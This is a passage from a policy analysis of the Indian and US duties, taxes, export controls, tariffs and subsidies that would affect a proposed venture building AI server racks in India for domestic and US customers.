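India has its own export controls. Its list of sensitive goods, known as SCOMET, largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement that covers very fast computers. The list probably covers AI racks, so the venture should expect to apply to India's Directorate General of Foreign Trade before its first shipment.

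### Indian duties and import authorisation

India promised under an international agreement on information technology to charge no basic customs duty on computers, and it charges none on servers, computer parts and most chips. That keeps parts cheap for the factory but leaves it without tariff protection at home, because a hyperscaler can also import a finished rack from Taiwan or Mexico without paying the duty.

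Parts for the venture's other products cost more to import. India commonly charges a 7.5–10% duty on electrical and cooling equipment, which helps a local manufacturer compete with imports but also makes its imported components more expensive.

Importers also pay India's integrated goods and services tax (IGST), which is 18% on most electronics. A business can normally deduct this from the tax it owes on its own sales, so IGST is more a cash-flow problem than a cost, though the problem can be large. On $7 million of parts for a single rack, the factory would pay $1.26 million. If it waited two months to recover that money, interest at 10% a year would cost it about $21,000, a seventh of a $150,000 assembly charge.

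In August 2023 the Directorate General of Foreign Trade restricted imports of servers, laptops and several other kinds of computer. Since that November, companies have needed an online authorisation to import them. The government has generally granted these authorisations and has extended the system in stages, so the system has served to monitor imports and has blocked few of them.

The restriction covers complete machines, not their components. It could still affect a plant that starts with imported compute trays, because each tray is a working server and customs officers could well classify it as one. A plant that imports boards and builds its own trays would avoid the problem. If India sharply limited the authorisations, imported racks would become harder to get, and the venture would gain a protected market.

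### US tariffs on Indian-made racks

The ordinary US duty on servers is also zero. In January 2026, President Trump used Section 232, a national security law, to add a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips and products containing them. The tariff covers some goods in the customs categories for computers and their parts, and importers of goods in those categories must declare whether it applies, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

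The US tariff on some imported semiconductors does not apply to goods for use in American data centres, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional tariff imposed on imports of some semiconductors*, so a hyperscaler importing racks for its own halls there should be exempt. The exemption may not last. JD Supra's *The Continued Utilization of Tariffs to Control the Semiconductor Industry* says that the Commerce Department had to review the market for data centre chips by July 1, 2026, which could lead to changes, and that a second phase could bring much broader tariffs.

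A newer proposal is a more serious threat. On November 25, 2026, the US Trade Representative proposed a tariff of up to 25% on all Indian goods, or 17% if India reaches a trade agreement that addresses American concerns, according to IANS's *US proposes tariffs of up to 25 pc on Indian goods (Ld)* (2026). The proposal relies on Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, and would take account of any Section 301 tariffs that India already faces. The new tariff is not yet in effect. Barua's *US proposes fresh tariffs on India, China and 14 other trading partners* reports that the US government plans hearings on January 25 before it settles the rates.

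Whether the proposed US tariff affects the venture depends on its exemptions. IANS's *US tariff proposal exempts Indian phones, leaves textiles exposed* (2026) reports that smartphones and specified products already facing national security duties would be exempt. Some servers are in the categories subject to those duties, which are imposed under Section 232, but a rack bound for an American data centre is exempt from them. Officials could therefore decide that the rack isn't "already facing" a duty and apply the new tariff to it.

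On a $7.8 million rack, the proposed rates would come to:

25% × $7.8 million = $1.95 million

17% × $7.8 million ≈ $1.33 million

Consigning the chips would not reduce the tariff, because US customs normally includes parts the buyer supplied free of charge in the rack's taxable value. If customers consigned 80% of the rack's value, the venture's sales from it would be about $1.56 million, less than the tariff at the full rate. Savings on Indian wages could not make up for that, so a hyperscaler would order the rack from Memphis or North Carolina instead.

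A factory that only assembles racks from imported parts might avoid a US tariff on Indian goods. US customs treats a product as coming from the country where it was last "substantially transformed" into something new. Officials could find that installing finished Taiwanese trays in a cabinet in India doesn't transform them, and charge the tariff for Taiwan instead. A plant that made its own boards and trays would be more exposed to the tariff on Indian goods, because its racks would be much more likely to count as Indian.

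### Two racks, border by border

Two identical Vera Rubin racks could both start with Taiwanese processors, with one going to a data centre in Visakhapatnam and the other to a hyperscaler in Virginia.

| Step | Rack for Visakhapatnam | Rack for Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Processors leave Taiwan | No US licence for India, but the seller checks the final user | The same |
| Parts enter India | No basic duty on chips, 18% IGST, authorisation if the trays count as servers | The same, but a bonded factory can postpone the tax |
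| Rack leaves the factory | 18% tax on the sale, less the tax already paid | No Indian tax on the sale, and probably an Indian export authorisation |
| Rack reaches the buyer | No further border, but US rules on Chinese users still apply | No US export licence, no ordinary duty, no Section 232 tariff and possibly a Section 301 tariff |

For the Indian sale, the venture would pay $1.26 million in tax on its parts and charge the buyer $1.4 million in tax on the finished rack. It would pass only the difference, about $144,000, to the government. A cloud company could normally deduct the $1.4 million from the tax on its own services. The rack for Virginia involves less tax in India, but its buyer could owe up to $1.95 million on arrival. The Indian sale is safer, but the factory would need exports to fill two gigawatts of annual capacity.

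### Which Indian incentives are still open

The most obvious subsidy, India's production-linked incentive scheme for IT hardware, stopped taking applications in August 2023. The scheme pays manufacturers for increasing their sales of servers, laptops and similar machines. The payments average about 5% of the extra sales, nearly as much as Jabil's whole margin. The government expanded the scheme in May 2023 with a budget of Rs 17,000 crore and approved 27 companies that November. Unless the government opens another round, the venture would compete in India against subsidised factories without a subsidy of its own.

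The venture has also missed a lower tax rate. New manufacturing companies could pay 15% corporate tax, before surcharges, if they began production by March 31, 2024. The lower rate would have cut the tax bill by about eight percentage points, or about $4.6 million a year on the $58 million of operating income in the earlier $1 billion example.

The government launched the Electronics Component Manufacturing Scheme in April 2025 with Rs 22,919 crore, and the 2026 Budget proposed raising this to Rs 40,000 crore. The scheme supports components such as multilayer circuit boards and computer enclosures, but not complete servers. Applications for components closed in September 2025, though the larger budget could fund another round. Makers of production machinery can apply until April 2027. The venture would benefit mainly by buying from suppliers that the scheme supports, and those suppliers may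 need years to make boards good enough for an AI rack.

Several more modest forms of help remain:

- **Bonded manufacturing.** A factory under customs supervision can import parts and machinery without paying duty upfront, and pays none on parts that it exports in finished goods. It can sell in India too, paying the duty at that point. This suits a plant with both kinds of customer.
- **Equipment from foreign customers.** The 2026 Budget gave foreign companies a five-year income tax exemption when they provide machinery or tooling to an Indian contract manufacturer of electronics in a bonded area. A hyperscaler could therefore own the test equipment in the Indian plant without creating an Indian tax bill on it.
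- **Parts stored near the factory.** Foreign suppliers that keep components in an Indian bonded warehouse can choose to have their profit treated as 2% of the invoice value. The resulting tax is about 0.7%, or $49,000 on $7 million of parts.
- **State incentives.** States offer cheap land, refunds of local taxes and contributions to building costs. In 2025 both Gujarat and Tamil Nadu announced payments on top of the national component scheme. Adani and Jabil can negotiate seriously only once they have a short list of sites.

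Subsidies could also make exporting harder, because the more openly India pays companies to export servers, the more easily Washington can justify a tariff on them. According to IANS, the US Trade Representative named information and communications technology among the sectors in which Indian policies particularly affected American commerce.

### Who receives the tax holiday to 2047

In June, Adani Enterprises claimed that the 2026 Budget's tax holiday for data centres "significantly enhances the global export competitiveness of India-based manufacturing". The Budget does not directly support this claim.

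Nirmala Sitharaman, India's finance minister, announced the tax holiday in her Budget speech on February 1, 2026. It applies to foreign companies that provide cloud services to customers around the world from data centres in India. They must serve their Indian customers through an Indian reseller, and an Indian company must own and operate the data centre. The holiday is meant to remove a risk that had worried foreign cloud companies: that running servers in India would let the tax authorities claim a share of their worldwide profits.

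The Indian company that owns the data centre still pays tax on its profits. If it belongs to the same group as the foreign cloud company, it can use a fixed profit margin of 15% on its costs, which makes its tax predictable. A company that makes racks benefits from neither measure, so the venture would owe the same tax with the holiday as without it.

The tax holiday could benefit the factory only by raising demand for racks. If it persuades Microsoft to serve European customers from Hyderabad, Microsoft will need racks there, and an Indian plant is well placed to supply them. But the policy doesn't require Indian equipment, so Microsoft would keep the tax holiday even if it imported every rack.

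Those sales would also be domestic. The tax holiday encourages India to export computing while the racks stay in the country, so it would reduce the venture's need to export hardware without making that hardware cheaper abroad. Adani would be more certain to gain from it as the owner of data centres than as the part-owner of a factory.
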